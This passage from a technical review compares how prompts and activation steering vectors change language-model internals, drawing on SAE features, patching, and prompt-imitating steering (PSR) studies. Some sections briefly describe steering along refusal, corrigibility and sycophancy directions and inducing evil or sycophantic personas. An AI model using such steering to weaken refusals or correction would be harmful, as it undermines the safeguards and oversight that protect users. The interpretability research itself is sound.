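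Kowalyshyn and colleagues also steered the model with the average difference between grid and ring states. At its natural length, this vector recovered only 9% of the effect, averaged over layers 20 to 28. At five times that length it recovered 45%, while a random vector of equal length recovered 2%. Averaging over many walks loses information specific to the current word, such as its neighbours. The extra length apparently made up for some of this loss, but the steered model still had difficulty with links that the context hadn't shown.

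### How steering size depends on the comparison

Whether a vector is unnaturally long depends on the comparison. Shih and colleagues' good and shuffled prompts contain the same words in the same format, so the model's states on them differ little at an early layer. The strength settings of 15 and 10 also make the vectors longer. Without them, the vectors would be only about 5 and 2.6 times as long as the natural change.

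*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared prompts containing five examples with prompts containing none. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the average difference in activations had a mean length of 20.5. Shih and colleagues' vector for the same model had a length of 20.2 after scaling, so by this comparison it is about as large as the change from adding examples. The two measurements use different tasks and usually different layers, so the match is only approximate, but it shows how much the ratio of 26 depends on using shuffled prompts as the baseline. Nadaf's vectors had an average length of about 280 in Gemma 2 9B and 10 to 13 in Mistral 7B, so only ratios within one model are meaningful.

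Mishra and colleagues proved that even a steering vector of ordinary length can put the model into a state that no prompt produces. That state matters only if it activates different computation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that interventions often move activations outside their natural distribution. This can be harmless, but it can also activate hidden circuits that misleadingly support the expected answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) makes such cases testable by adding pathways to a pretrained model. These pathways have no effect on the benchmark prompts, so the researchers know when an intervention has worked through one of them. A similar test could show how often oversized steering vectors work through hidden circuits.

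In Llama, only the translation vector worked. Other directions of equal length did little or favoured the wrong answer, so size alone does not explain the effect. In Qwen, three other directions worked at least as well as the past-tense vector, including a vector for a different task. Steering there may disrupt the influence of the shuffled examples, so that the model falls back on its ordinary knowledge of verbs. If so, a prompt and a vector could give the same answer because the prompt identifies the task and the vector removes a distraction. The contrast may not reflect a general difference between Qwen and Llama, because the task, layer and strength also differed.

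### Removing the vector and reassigning the answers

Shih and colleagues tested how long the steered run depends on the vector itself by adding it at the usual layer and subtracting it at a later one. The subtraction leaves whatever the layers in between have written in response to the vector. If those layers had already converted it into a self-sustaining task state, the effect should survive.

The researchers tested 14 directions that steered well, seven each in Qwen and Llama, drawn from four tasks. Much of the steering effect remained only when they subtracted the vector late in the network, at blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama. Comparison directions began to affect the answer at blocks 9 to 15 in Qwen and 8 to 10 in Llama. The researchers call these depths similar and conclude that the test does not isolate an early task-specific state, but the two sets of layers are far apart.

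Late joining could produce this result. The vector would stay in the residual stream, as the reading heads' output would in a prompted run, until the execution stage used it. A separate route that starts late would produce the same result. The test could also exaggerate the dependence on the vector. If the intervening layers had removed part of it, subtracting the full vector would push the model in the opposite direction. Subtracting the reading heads' output from a prompted run in the same way would show whether prompted runs depend on that output for as long.

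In a supplementary test, the researchers added the unchanged vector only after the final block. This had almost no effect (−0.03 in Qwen and 0.06 in Llama), so the vector doesn't work simply by raising the scores of answer words. They set these comparisons aside because one control direction narrowly missed its required length, but the final-block result doesn't use that control.

They also asked whether the vector carries an abstract signal for "the correct answer". They gave the model two arbitrary labels and changed which one stood for the correct answer. Let g₀ be the vector's effect on the score of label 0 minus label 1 when label 0 is correct, and g₁ the same effect when label 1 is correct. They calculated

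S = (g₀ − g₁)/2 and T = (g₀ + g₁)/2

A vector that favours whichever label is correct might give g₀ = 1 and g₁ = −1, so S = 1 and T = 0. One that always favours label 0 might give g₀ = g₁ = 1, so S = 0 and T = 1. The measured values were S = −0.32 and T = −1.09 in Qwen, and S = −0.25 and T = 0.23 in Llama. The Qwen vector therefore favoured label 1 under both assignments. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment in 93% of pairs and Llama in 70%.

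The vectors therefore do not carry a general signal for correctness. This rules out only a narrow explanation, since there was little reason to expect a vector for past tense to carry such a signal. The researchers did not run the same test with an activation copied from a good prompt, so the result doesn't show that a prompt would behave differently.

### Steering towards answers that the decoder can't read

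Nadaf studied 12 tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Nadaf added the difference vectors described above at the last token and reported the accuracy for the best layer and strength. To test whether the unsteered model already contained the answer, Nadaf applied the final decoder after each layer and checked whether the correct token was among the top ten.

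In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the decoder found the answer in fewer than 10% of cases at every layer. Only 3 combinations showed the reverse. In the base Llama model, steering at layer 4 gave the right capital 88% of the time for one wording of the question, while the decoder never found more than 5.6% of the capitals. Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than answers. Decoding the vectors themselves gave mostly unrelated words, whereas Todd and colleagues' vector for capitals in GPT-J decoded to names of capital cities.

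The decoder results come from runs without the vector, which makes the comparison less surprising. Llama named only 8% of the capitals in those runs, so there was little reason to expect a decoder to find the answer. A more flexible decoder, a small neural network that Nadaf trained on the activations, did recover information about the answer in 5 of the 10 combinations.

Nadaf also decoded the steered runs, which is more relevant to how steering works. The best result for capitals in the base Llama model was still only 7.8%, but in the instruction-tuned Mistral model the share of readable object colours rose from 1.2% to 91.8%. Nadaf suggests that vectors in Mistral write answers into directions that the decoder reads, while vectors in Llama and Gemma change attention or the behaviour of MLPs without making the answers readable to the decoder.

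Differences in scoring may account for part of this contrast. After the last layer, the decoder's reading is the model's prediction for the next token, so a model that names 88% of capitals with its next token can't have a reading of 7.8% there. But Nadaf counts steering as successful if the answer appears anywhere in the next five tokens, so the model may have written another word first. The difference between families isn't strict either, since capitals remained almost unreadable in the instruction-tuned Mistral model. Nadaf also didn't decode the runs with five examples. If capitals were equally hard to read in those runs, prompting and steering would have unreadable states in common.

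For the patching experiment, Nadaf used vectors from different wordings of the same task, such as "The capital of France is" and "capital(France) =". One run received a vector from the matching wording and the other a vector from the wrong wording. Nadaf then swapped the state at one layer and measured the share of correct outputs. Both runs were steered, so the result cannot locate a merge point between steering and prompting. In the table, B is a base model and I an instruction-tuned one. Steering accuracy is the range over all six models, and the other columns give the best recovery at any layer:

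| Task | Steering accuracy | Gemma B / I | Llama B / I | Mistral B / I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 82–98% | 100% / 80% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| First letter | 36–78% | 100% / 100% | 93% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Antonym | 74–88% | 60% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 7% / 100% |
| Capital | 24–98% | 87% / 0% | 87% / 87% | 47% / 0% |
| Object colour | 36–72% | 47% / 0% | 73% / 87% | 100% / 93% |
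| English to Spanish | 80–91% | 0% / 20% | 0% / 13% | 20% / 13% |

Nadaf interprets high recovery as a sign that the vector's effect is concentrated at particular layers. Average recovery over all cases and layers was highest in Llama (28% to 30%) and lowest in the instruction-tuned Gemma model (10%). But recovery did not consistently track steering accuracy. Vectors for English to Spanish steered well in every model but recovered almost nothing, and the instruction-tuned Gemma model reached 98% on capitals with steering and 0% with patching.

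The choice of cases may be responsible. The number of pairs Nadaf reports skipping in each model equals the number of poor-quality vectors among pairs that looked alike but transferred badly. This suggests that all the patching cases came from such failures, in which case they would not be representative of successful steering.

In the transfer tests, vectors taken from one wording of a prompt usually worked almost as well with another. For antonyms in the base Llama model, average accuracy was 73.8% with the same wording and 74.4% with different ones, but for English to Spanish it fell from 83.3% to 65.6%. The cosine similarity between two vectors explained at most 1.1 percentage points of the variation in transfer beyond what the task explained. Vectors from differently worded prompts can therefore point in different directions but be interchangeable in their effect, as expected if the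 prompts feed a common later stage. This evidence is modest because nearly all the wordings already name the task. The vector may mainly make the model answer immediately, which would help with any of them.

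## Sparse autoencoder features under prompting and steering

Swapping activations can show the layer by which a run has the information it needs, but not what that information is. SAE features can help identify it. If a prompt and a steering vector activate the same features in the layers above the injection, and both runs depend on those features, the two methods probably share a mechanism from those layers on.

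### Features that detect a task and features that execute it

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, traced features in Gemma 1 2B, an 18-layer model, and found two notable kinds. They used 23 tasks, such as capitals, antonyms and translation, with prompts containing examples such as "hot → cold, big → small".

Task-detection features activate when the text has just completed an instance of the task, for example at "cold" after "hot". In the prompts, 97% of their activation fell on the answers in the examples. Task-execution features activate just before the answer, and in the prompts 90% of their activation fell on the arrows. In ordinary prose, the task-execution feature for antonyms is active on the "and" of phrases like "hot and cold".

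Detection features worked best for steering at layer 11 and execution features at layer 12. To test whether detection features activate execution features, the researchers removed the detection features' directions while holding the attention patterns fixed. The corresponding execution features became much less active, except for professions and gerunds, where the link was weak. Since the two kinds of feature are at different tokens, only attention heads can carry information between them. Holding the patterns fixed limits the test to what the heads copy. This may understate the role of detection, since Wang and colleagues found that comparing examples mainly improves where the heads attend.

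Kharlapenko and colleagues also searched for circuits in which each node is one feature at one type of token, such as the arrows. Circuits of 500 nodes in layers 10 to 17 reached an average faithfulness of 0.6. When the researchers ablated features only in layers 11 and 12, 10 to 60 nodes were enough to reach the same score. Removing the most important nodes for one task until its faithfulness fell to 0.3 mostly harmed that task and closely related ones, such as other translation tasks. But a faithfulness of 0.6 leaves a good deal unexplained, and the search left out the first ten layers, where the method's estimates were poorer.

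### What an injected task vector skips and shares

The researchers found the execution features by breaking task vectors into SAE features. Feeding a task vector straight into the autoencoder gave more than ten active features on average, most of them irrelevant, and the rebuilt vector steered less well. They therefore developed task vector cleaning, which adjusts the feature weights θ according to how well they steer:

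1. Encode the task vector with the SAE to get starting values for θ.
2. Build a vector from θ, add it at the arrow in prompts without examples, and measure how improbable the model finds the correct answers.
3. Change θ to minimise

   loss = −log P(correct answers) + λ Σ|θ_i|

The second term pushes unnecessary weights to zero. In Gemma 1 2B, this removed about 70% of the features while keeping or improving the vector's effect. Usually only a few of the remaining features could improve task performance by themselves, and these mostly affected a single task. The others had much weaker and less specific effects. Translation from English was an exception, because several target languages shared one general feature and required another to specify the language.

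On this account, injecting a task vector into a bare query skips detection. The query has no example answers to activate the detection features, and the vector supplies the execution features that attention would otherwise activate. Later layers then receive the same kind of input as in a prompted run, as late joining predicts.

There is direct evidence that prompting and steering share causally important features at the injection layer. The execution features that steer bare queries also have large effects in the circuits found in prompted runs. However, some of this agreement is automatic because the task vectors came from prompted runs. Kharlapenko and colleagues did not check whether injected and prompted runs have the same features in the layers above, although they had already trained the autoencoders needed for the comparison, covering all 18 layers.

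Steering can also begin one step earlier. The researchers added a made-up example to the prompt and injected detection features at its answer. These features also usually helped mainly their own task. Their effect presumably depends on the attention heads that read the example, so whether steering skips those heads depends on which features are injected and at which token.

The prompted run may depend on more than the execution features. When the researchers subtracted features at the arrows of prompts with 32 examples, the damage was much less specific to one task, and features unrelated to any particular task also mattered. So a vector that is enough for a bare query may contain only part of what a full prompt uses.

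### Why different features can produce the same text

A feature's usual label describes the text that activates it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate this from what the feature makes the model write. For each feature, they decode its direction into the 20 words it most promotes and compute two scores. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also among those 20 words. The output score measures whether strengthening the feature makes the model produce them:

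S_out = P(steered) − P(unsteered), where P = (1 − r/V) p

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 words after the neutral text "In my experience,", r is that word's rank among all possible next tokens, and V is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a word ranked 100th has a rank factor of 0.999, so the score is close to a difference in probability.

Arad and colleagues computed input and output scores for 100 randomly chosen features per layer in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, about 6,800 in total. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Most features scored near zero on at least one measure. A few scored high on both, but the paper shows them only in a scatter plot and doesn't report what share of features they make up.

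A layer-8 feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Strengthening it moderately had no visible effect, and strengthening it further made the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary". A layer-22 feature for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and at a suitable strength it produced coherent text about a girl's hair.

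Suppose a prompt asks for a sentence about hair. In early layers, features that recognise the word activate on the instruction. Attention heads carry this information forward, and output features promote "hair" near the end. A steering vector made from the layer-22 output feature can produce the same sentence without the earlier features. The prompted and steered runs can therefore use different features at the injection layer and still converge later, provided that the prompted run also comes to use that output feature. If it promotes the word through other features, the two runs stay separate until closer to the output.

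The two scores don't cover every kind of feature. Both tended to be low in the middle layers, where experimenters often add steering vectors. But a low output score doesn't show that a feature is causally unimportant. For example, an antonym feature should promote "cold" after "hot" and "small" after "big", so no fixed list of 20 words can describe its effect.

Choosing features by output score improves steering, although by less than the reported two- to threefold gain. Arad and colleagues calculated that gain against the SAE results originally published for AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. In their own runs on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the benchmark score from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. The published score for prompting is about 1.07.

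### Features that an instruction activates

Researchers can also start from the prompt and test whether the features it activates can steer the model. *SAIF* (2025) compares each input with and without an instruction, finds the features the instruction activates most consistently, and builds a steering vector from them. This vector matches the prompt's features at the injection layer by design, but may still fail to produce the instructed behaviour.

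Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B at layer 31 with single features that an instruction had activated, and obtained mixed results. An instruction to write in lower case replaced two of the five features that were most active at the end of the prompt. Steering with either new feature gave lower-case text in 91% to 92% of cases, compared with 80% for the instruction itself, although neither feature's automatic label had any obvious connection to lower case. An instruction to write in JSON, a data format, added three features with fitting labels, but steering with them succeeded only 44%, 26% and 0% of the time. Steering with a feature that a prompt activates can thus be enough to produce the behaviour, but neither the feature's activity nor its label guarantees this.

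When the model was instructed to include particular words, its ten most active features barely changed, and Xie found no single feature that controlled the behaviour. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that constant vectors are poor at producing exact wording. The instruction may still have changed the model's state, since the relevant information could be in less active features, at other tokens, or in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

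For mathematical reasoning, steering with one feature worked about as well as adding one word to the prompt. Xie used the base models and counted an answer as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in the response:

| Model | Benchmark | No help | One added word | One steered feature | Eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GSM8K | 5.8% | 18.4% ("Since") | 18.9% | 27.3% |
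| Gemma 2 2B | SVAMP | 39.7% | 44.2% ("Since") | 43.5% | 48.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | 22.4% | 51.6% ("to") | 52.2% | 69.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | SVAMP | 64.7% | 68.3% ("to") | 70.8% | 80.6% |

On two other benchmarks, accuracy with the word and with the feature differed by less than 0.3 percentage points in both models. Xie reduced the steering strength quickly after the first token, because constant steering made the 2B model repeat "Since". In the 9B model, the best settings for GSM8K cut the strength to an eighth of its initial value by the third token. The vector therefore acts mostly on the opening words, which can then guide the rest of the response, as could the "To" produced by Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vector. Similar accuracy is weaker evidence of convergence than agreement on individual questions, which Xie doesn't report.

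### How consistent a feature's effects are

Even when the same feature is active in a prompted run and a steered run, it may do different things in each. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much a feature's effect varies with its context. They removed one feature at a time from the layer-12 activations of Gemma 2 2B, in up to 64 contexts per feature, and recorded the change in the raw scores of all possible next tokens. One of their measures of consistency is the average cosine similarity between these changes:

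C = average of cos(Δ_i, Δ_k) over all pairs of different contexts i and k

A value of 1 means that removing the feature always shifts the scores in the same direction, and a value near 0 means that the directions have little in common on average.

The study compared two groups of features in three types of autoencoder. "Value-like" features helped determine which country a city is in, while "pointer-like" features were active in at least 90% of examples of tasks such as copying a word or following a made-up rule. In one autoencoder, removing nine pointer-like features cut accuracy on a task with arbitrary word labels from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average.

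Almost none of the features had a single consistent effect:

| | Value-like features | Pointer-like features |
|---|---|---|
| Features with enough data | 10,632 | 239 |
| One consistent direction | 25 | 3 |
| Some other low-dimensional pattern | about 2,060 | 3 |
| Diffuse or high-dimensional | 2,589 | 74 |
| No pattern that the method could classify | 5,960 | 159 |

The counts are totals across the three autoencoders and, for pointer-like features, across four tasks, so a feature that recurs in several tasks counts more than once.

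A fixed vector can have different effects on different inputs. Todd and colleagues' antonym vector, for example, makes different words more likely for different queries. Hoang and colleagues suggest that fixed vectors may be insufficient for controlling operations such as copying, because the effect has to change with the word being copied, but that requirement alone doesn't rule out a fixed vector. A feature that triggers a computation should have a diffuse effect. Hoang and colleagues also removed features instead of adding them, so their results don't directly predict how well these features steer.

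Prompting and steering may therefore activate the same feature without it having the same effect in both. To test this, one would need to remove the feature from both runs on the same query and check whether the same next tokens become more or less likely. If "Warsaw" becomes less likely in both, the feature probably has the same effect. Averaging over different queries could hide this agreement, because the right answer changes from one to the next.

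### The nearest thing to a side-by-side comparison

No published study appears to report how much the later-layer features of prompted and steered runs overlap. The closest measurement is by Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*. Morise steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to ask particular kinds of question about a topic, such as how to implement a proposal. In one experiment, Morise fed the model prepared text by teacher forcing and added the steering vector at layer 16 at a single token. Morise then used autoencoders at layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 31 to record which features were active.

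Morise compared these records with how often each feature is active on text that contains the target kind of question. If a feature is active with probability p in the steered runs and q in the target text, its divergence is

j = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event. A feature that is active 90% of the time in one set and 10% in the other contributes 0.53 bits, and one that is equally common in both contributes nothing. The total is the sum over all features.

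In every layer measured, the total fell and then rose as Morise increased the steering strength, and it was lowest at a similar strength across layers. Adding the vector therefore moved later features towards those of the target text, but adding too much moved them away again. Little of the effect remained at the next token, apart from what the measurement window carried over from the steered token.

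This shows that steering affects later features in an orderly way, but not that a prompt would affect them in the same way. The target was text containing the desired questions, not runs in which the model had been instructed to produce them. Adding up the features also hides which ones account for the change. Part of the effect could come from the vector itself, which stays in the residual stream after layer 16, so an autoencoder at layer 20 can respond to it even if the layers between don't use it.

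Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, avoid unnatural activations by measuring the text instead. They let a steered model write, feed its text back through the model without steering, and compare the average feature activations with those for unsteered text:

y = mean of f(steered text) − mean of f(unsteered text)

In Gemma 2 2B, steering with a feature for months mostly did not make the model write months. The feature responds to a month that follows a day, as in "1st of January", and steering with it increased the activity of features for the digits of years. Steering with a feature for "say" likewise increased the activity of a feature for "hello". Both results would be expected if the model processes the added feature as though the corresponding text had just appeared in its input.

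The researchers then fitted a linear map from 50,000 steering vectors to their effects and used it to design vectors that would increase a chosen feature's activation. For London, such a vector scored 0.54 on a combined measure of topic and coherence, while the London feature's own direction scored 0.006. So the direction a model uses to recognise a topic can work poorly for making it write about that topic.

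Feeding generated text back into the model is a good way to find a steering vector's side effects, but it cannot show whether the vector shares a mechanism with a prompt. If a prompted model and a steered model write the same words, feeding those words back under the same conditions gives exactly the same features, regardless of how each model produced the words.

### How autoencoders misread steering vectors

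An autoencoder learns to rebuild ordinary activations, and a steering vector is the difference between two of them. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed how misleading the result can be. They took a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, and fed it to the encoder

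f(a) = σ(Wa + b)

where σ sets negative values to zero. The most active feature had a value of 95.0. For a vector consisting only of zeros, the same feature had a value of 89.1, and four of the top five features were the same for both vectors. The encoder was mostly reporting its own constant term b, because the steering vector was much shorter than a normal activation.

Lengthening the vector does not solve the problem. Ordinary activations have a strongly negative component along that top feature whatever the text, and the constant of 86.2 offsets it, so the feature normally stays near zero. Subtracting one activation from another cancels the negative component, which leaves nothing for the constant to offset, and multiplying the difference by ten does not restore the component.

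Negative changes cause a separate error. Suppose a feature has a value of 2 on prompts that show a behaviour and 9 on prompts that don't (the negative prompts). The steering vector should reduce it by 7, but the encoder cannot return a negative number and gives 0. Of the features active on either set of prompts for corrigibility, 51.2% were more active on the negative set. The autoencoder can also wrongly report a different feature as active. One feature that was active only on negative prompts had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with another that was rarely active on either set. The steering vector pointed away from the first feature and so towards the second, which the autoencoder reported as active.

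Mayne and colleagues proposed encoding the positive and negative prompts separately and then subtracting, which gives the correct −7 in this example. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, a 2024 post, had already reported an encouraging result for this approach in Phi-3 Mini. Without using the encoder, an algorithm that looks for the few features that best rebuild a vector reduced a refusal direction to two features. Encoding harmful and harmless prompts and subtracting the averages gave the same two. However, no small set of features reproduced sycophancy steering in the Gemma models.

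Later methods use both remedies. Task vector cleaning uses the encoder only to set starting values and evaluates features by their effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes methods that first encode contrasting inputs, then combine positive and negative features into one vector. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the encoder as a set of detectors without known labels and the decoder's directions as the features. This distinction matters because a steering vector can activate a feature's detector without containing much of that feature's direction.

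Most of these problems arise when a steering vector is encoded on its own. A comparison of prompted and steered runs would encode the complete state h + αs, which still has the normal components, so the encoder's constant should not dominate at moderate strengths. Feature values still cannot fall below zero, however, so the comparison would not show when steering pushes an inactive feature further down. A large α can also take the state outside the range of natural activations, where the autoencoder's output is again unreliable.

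### Controls for a feature comparison

A sound comparison would feed the same response tokens to the prompted, steered and baseline runs, encode each complete state, and subtract the baseline's features, keeping the sign of each difference. Without the subtraction, the overlap can look much too high. Suppose the prompted and steered runs each have 60 active features and share 48 of them, so the overlap is 48 out of 72, or 67%. If 45 of the shared features and none of the others are also active in the baseline, each run has added only 15 features, and the two runs share 3 of these. The overlap of the added features is then 3 out of 27, or 11%.

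Several further checks would make the result easier to interpret:

- **Reference values:** Two differently worded prompts for the same task indicate how much overlap is realistic, since even they may not activate the same features. A prompt for an unrelated task and a random vector of the same length as s indicate how much arises without any shared mechanism.
- **The vector's direct trace:** Encoding the baseline state at a later layer plus αs shows which features respond to the vector just because it is still in the stream. Only changes beyond these are evidence that the intervening layers have processed it.
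- **What the features miss:** If replacing a state with its SAE reconstruction removes the behaviour in either run, the features don't contain the mechanism. When Hoang and colleagues removed groups of features to measure accuracy, they added the reconstruction error back, so that the error itself could not cause the loss.
- **Damage to the model:** *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that subtracting three features together eliminated a set of related words from the output. At the mildest negative setting, a standard check flagged only 4.2% of the responses as degenerate, but the model was in fact writing placeholder text. The disappearance of a behaviour is evidence that it needs a feature only if the rest of the output stays normal.

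Removing the features that the prompted and steered runs share, with other equally active features removed as a control, would settle whether the runs use a common mechanism. If both runs lose the behaviour, the shared features are part of a common mechanism. If only the prompted run loses it, the steering vector can also produce the behaviour without them, even if the two feature lists look almost identical.

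## Steering methods built to imitate a prompt

Researchers usually build steering vectors to change behaviour, and any resemblance to a prompt's internal effect is a by-product. A few have instead built interventions to reproduce that effect, which can also help explain how the prompt works. If adding one fixed vector reproduces what the prompt does to the activations, the prompt is in effect a steering vector. If only a more complicated intervention works, the added complexity indicates what a fixed vector leaves out.

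### Writing a prompt as an intervention

Heyman and Vandeputte treat a prompt's effect on token i of a response, Δ_i, as the same kind of intervention as steering. They distinguish the accumulated effect at a layer, which includes everything the prompt has done up to that point, from the local effect, which includes only what that layer adds by attending to the prompt again.

Suppose a prompt has moved a token's activation 2 units along some direction after layer 9 and 5 units after layer 10. The accumulated effect at layer 10 is 5 units. If layer 10 would have turned the existing 2 units into 4 without attending to the prompt again, the prompt's local effect at that layer is 1 unit.

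Two assumptions would reduce the accumulated effect to an ordinary steering vector:

1. The prompt moves every token along the same direction, so that Δ_i = c_i s.
2. It moves every token equally far, so that c_i = α for every i.

The second assumption fails. When Heyman and Vandeputte prompted Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to be sycophantic, the effect at layer 16 was strong on some tokens and barely present on others. It was consistently stronger at sentence boundaries and at points where the response could turn towards or away from sycophancy. Effects were also uneven for other traits and models. A constant vector therefore changes the activations of many tokens that a prompt barely affects.

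The local effects also varied across layers. In some layers the prompt added almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question. In 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait, the layer used for single-layer steering was the last one with a large local effect or the one after it. Steering may therefore work best around the layer where the model finishes reading the prompt. A vector added there has few reading heads left to bypass, and the two runs could merge soon afterwards. The match is only approximate, though, because the earlier work that selected these layers tested only every fourth layer, as Izawa and colleagues point out. That work also did not include Llama-3.2-3B, which accounts for three of the nine combinations.

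### A separate strength for each token

Heyman and Vandeputte keep the first assumption and relax the second. Their Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) models calculate a coefficient from each token's own activation h_i:

h_i ← h_i + α λ(h_i) s, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

Training sets the vector s, the weights w and the constant b separately for each behaviour and layer. If w · h + b is 2.5 at a full stop and −1 at the next word, steering adds 2.5αs to the activation at the full stop and leaves the activation at the next word unchanged.

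The formula resembles attention, in which a token's own state partly determines how much it receives from the prompt. In a PSR model, w acts roughly as a stored key and s as a stored value.

The single-layer version is meant to reproduce the accumulated effect with one intervention. The all-layer version intervenes in every layer, each time on a state already changed by the earlier interventions. Heyman and Vandeputte trained both versions in two ways. Activation matching minimises the squared difference between the steered and prompted activations. For the single-layer version, this covers the injection layer and all later ones. Likelihood training only makes the prompted response more probable, without matching the internal states. For personas, they kept only training responses that were coherent and showed the trait, so the models imitated successful prompts and could in principle do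 better than the average prompt.

They first tested evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. The table gives the average trait score when the steered text was as coherent as the prompted text. All the steered rows except difference-in-means use activation matching:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
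| Constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

When steering was applied at one layer, token-specific strengths added 9 to 25 points. Intervening in all layers helped more, and constant vectors then did almost as well as PSR. Prompting therefore does affect some tokens more strongly than others, but a steered model can express a persona without the intervention supplying that variation.

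On AxBench, the all-layer PSR model trained by activation matching scored higher than prompting in both Gemma 2 2B (0.871 against 0.731) and Gemma 2 9B (1.120 against 1.075). These higher scores do not imply better imitation, since in the 2B model PSR expressed the target concept more strongly than the prompt did (1.064 against 0.719, out of 2) and answered the question less well (1.427 against 1.760).

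### Success without fidelity

Single-layer PSR worked better for personas with activation matching than with likelihood training in all three models. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it scored 74.7 with activation matching and 45.0 with likelihood training. This suggests that the vectors work through a mechanism related to the prompt's, since there would otherwise be no obvious reason for closer imitation to help. But the advantage could also come from a richer training signal, because activation matching provides thousands of target numbers for each token, whereas likelihood training provides one probability.

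For format instructions, such as avoiding commas or writing in JSON, the order reversed. Heyman and Vandeputte used 12 types of instruction from IFEval and measured how often the response complied:

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or steering | 11.9% | 10.6% | 6.8% | 11.4% |
| PSR, one layer, activation matching | 29.3% | 39.0% | 22.3% | 47.5% |
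| PSR, one layer, likelihood | 62.8% | 54.9% | 62.7% | 66.1% |
| PSR, all layers, activation matching | 48.8% | 61.2% | 54.1% | 71.3% |
| PSR, all layers, likelihood | 69.0% | 68.7% | 61.1% | 71.9% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 72.5% | 66.8% | 61.8% | 85.7% |

For several instruction types, activation matching hardly reduced the error. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that shifting activations along one direction per layer cannot reproduce the changes these instructions cause. Yet likelihood training often yielded a direction that produced the required format. A model can evidently follow an instruction without most of the internal changes the instruction normally causes.

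The vector could have low fidelity and still act on the same later components as the instruction. Suppose an instruction changes the state equally along 100 perpendicular directions, and only one of them controls the format. Reproducing that direction would produce the right format but reduce the squared error by only 1%. Likelihood training would favor that direction, while activation matching would weight all 100 directions equally.

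The experiment may also exaggerate the difference between the two objectives, because Heyman and Vandeputte fixed α at 1 for this benchmark. An intervention trained to minimise squared error tends to make a change too small when it can predict only part of that change, so a larger α might have helped the activation-matched models. Likelihood training, by contrast, can learn whatever strength produces the behaviour.

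Five of the 12 instruction types require an argument, such as the number of sections to write, which a single vector for "include sections" cannot supply. This does not explain the gap between the two training objectives. When the researchers excluded those types, single-layer PSR in Phi-3-mini still complied only 29.3% of the time with activation matching, compared with 69.7% with likelihood training. On AxBench, likelihood training gave the better single-layer score in Gemma 2 2B (0.618 against 0.367), while activation matching gave the better score in the 9B model (0.900 against 0.667), so which objective works better doesn't depend only on the kind of behaviour.

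Adding the likelihood-trained single-layer intervention to a run that already contained the instruction raised compliance by 7 to 24 percentage points, so the instruction alone had not pushed whatever the intervention acts on to its limit.

### Where the activations become alike

To measure fidelity directly, Heyman and Vandeputte compared each method's accumulated effect Δ̂_i with the prompt's:

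relative error = ‖Δ_i − Δ̂_i‖ / ‖Δ_i‖

A value of 0 means perfect imitation, and 1 means the method is no closer to the prompted run than an unsteered run is. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, all-layer PSR with activation matching matched the sycophancy prompt more closely from layer 10 onwards than a differently worded sycophancy prompt did.

The match is less close than it sounds, because training covered five wordings and the intervention could learn their average. If each wording's effect is a shared effect plus its own deviation, and the deviations are equal in size and perpendicular, two wordings are about 1.41 times as far from each other as either is from the shared effect. An intervention that learned only the shared effect could therefore match one wording more closely than a second wording does. Still, the shared effect is probably the part that matters for sycophancy.

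The single-layer methods had errors above 1 at the injection layer and below 1 in later layers. With a constant vector, the effect's distribution over tokens had also begun to resemble the prompt's by layer 26. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the model partly recovers its default behaviour after an unnatural intervention. These results fit late joining, which predicts that runs differ at first and become more alike later.

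Part of the initial error comes from the measure. If a constant vector of length 4 points in exactly the right direction, and the prompt moves two tokens by 8 and by 1, the relative errors are 0.5 and 3, which average 1.75, although only the strength is wrong. The later agreement is also weak evidence because layer 26 is close to the output, and the layers just above the injection are more informative.

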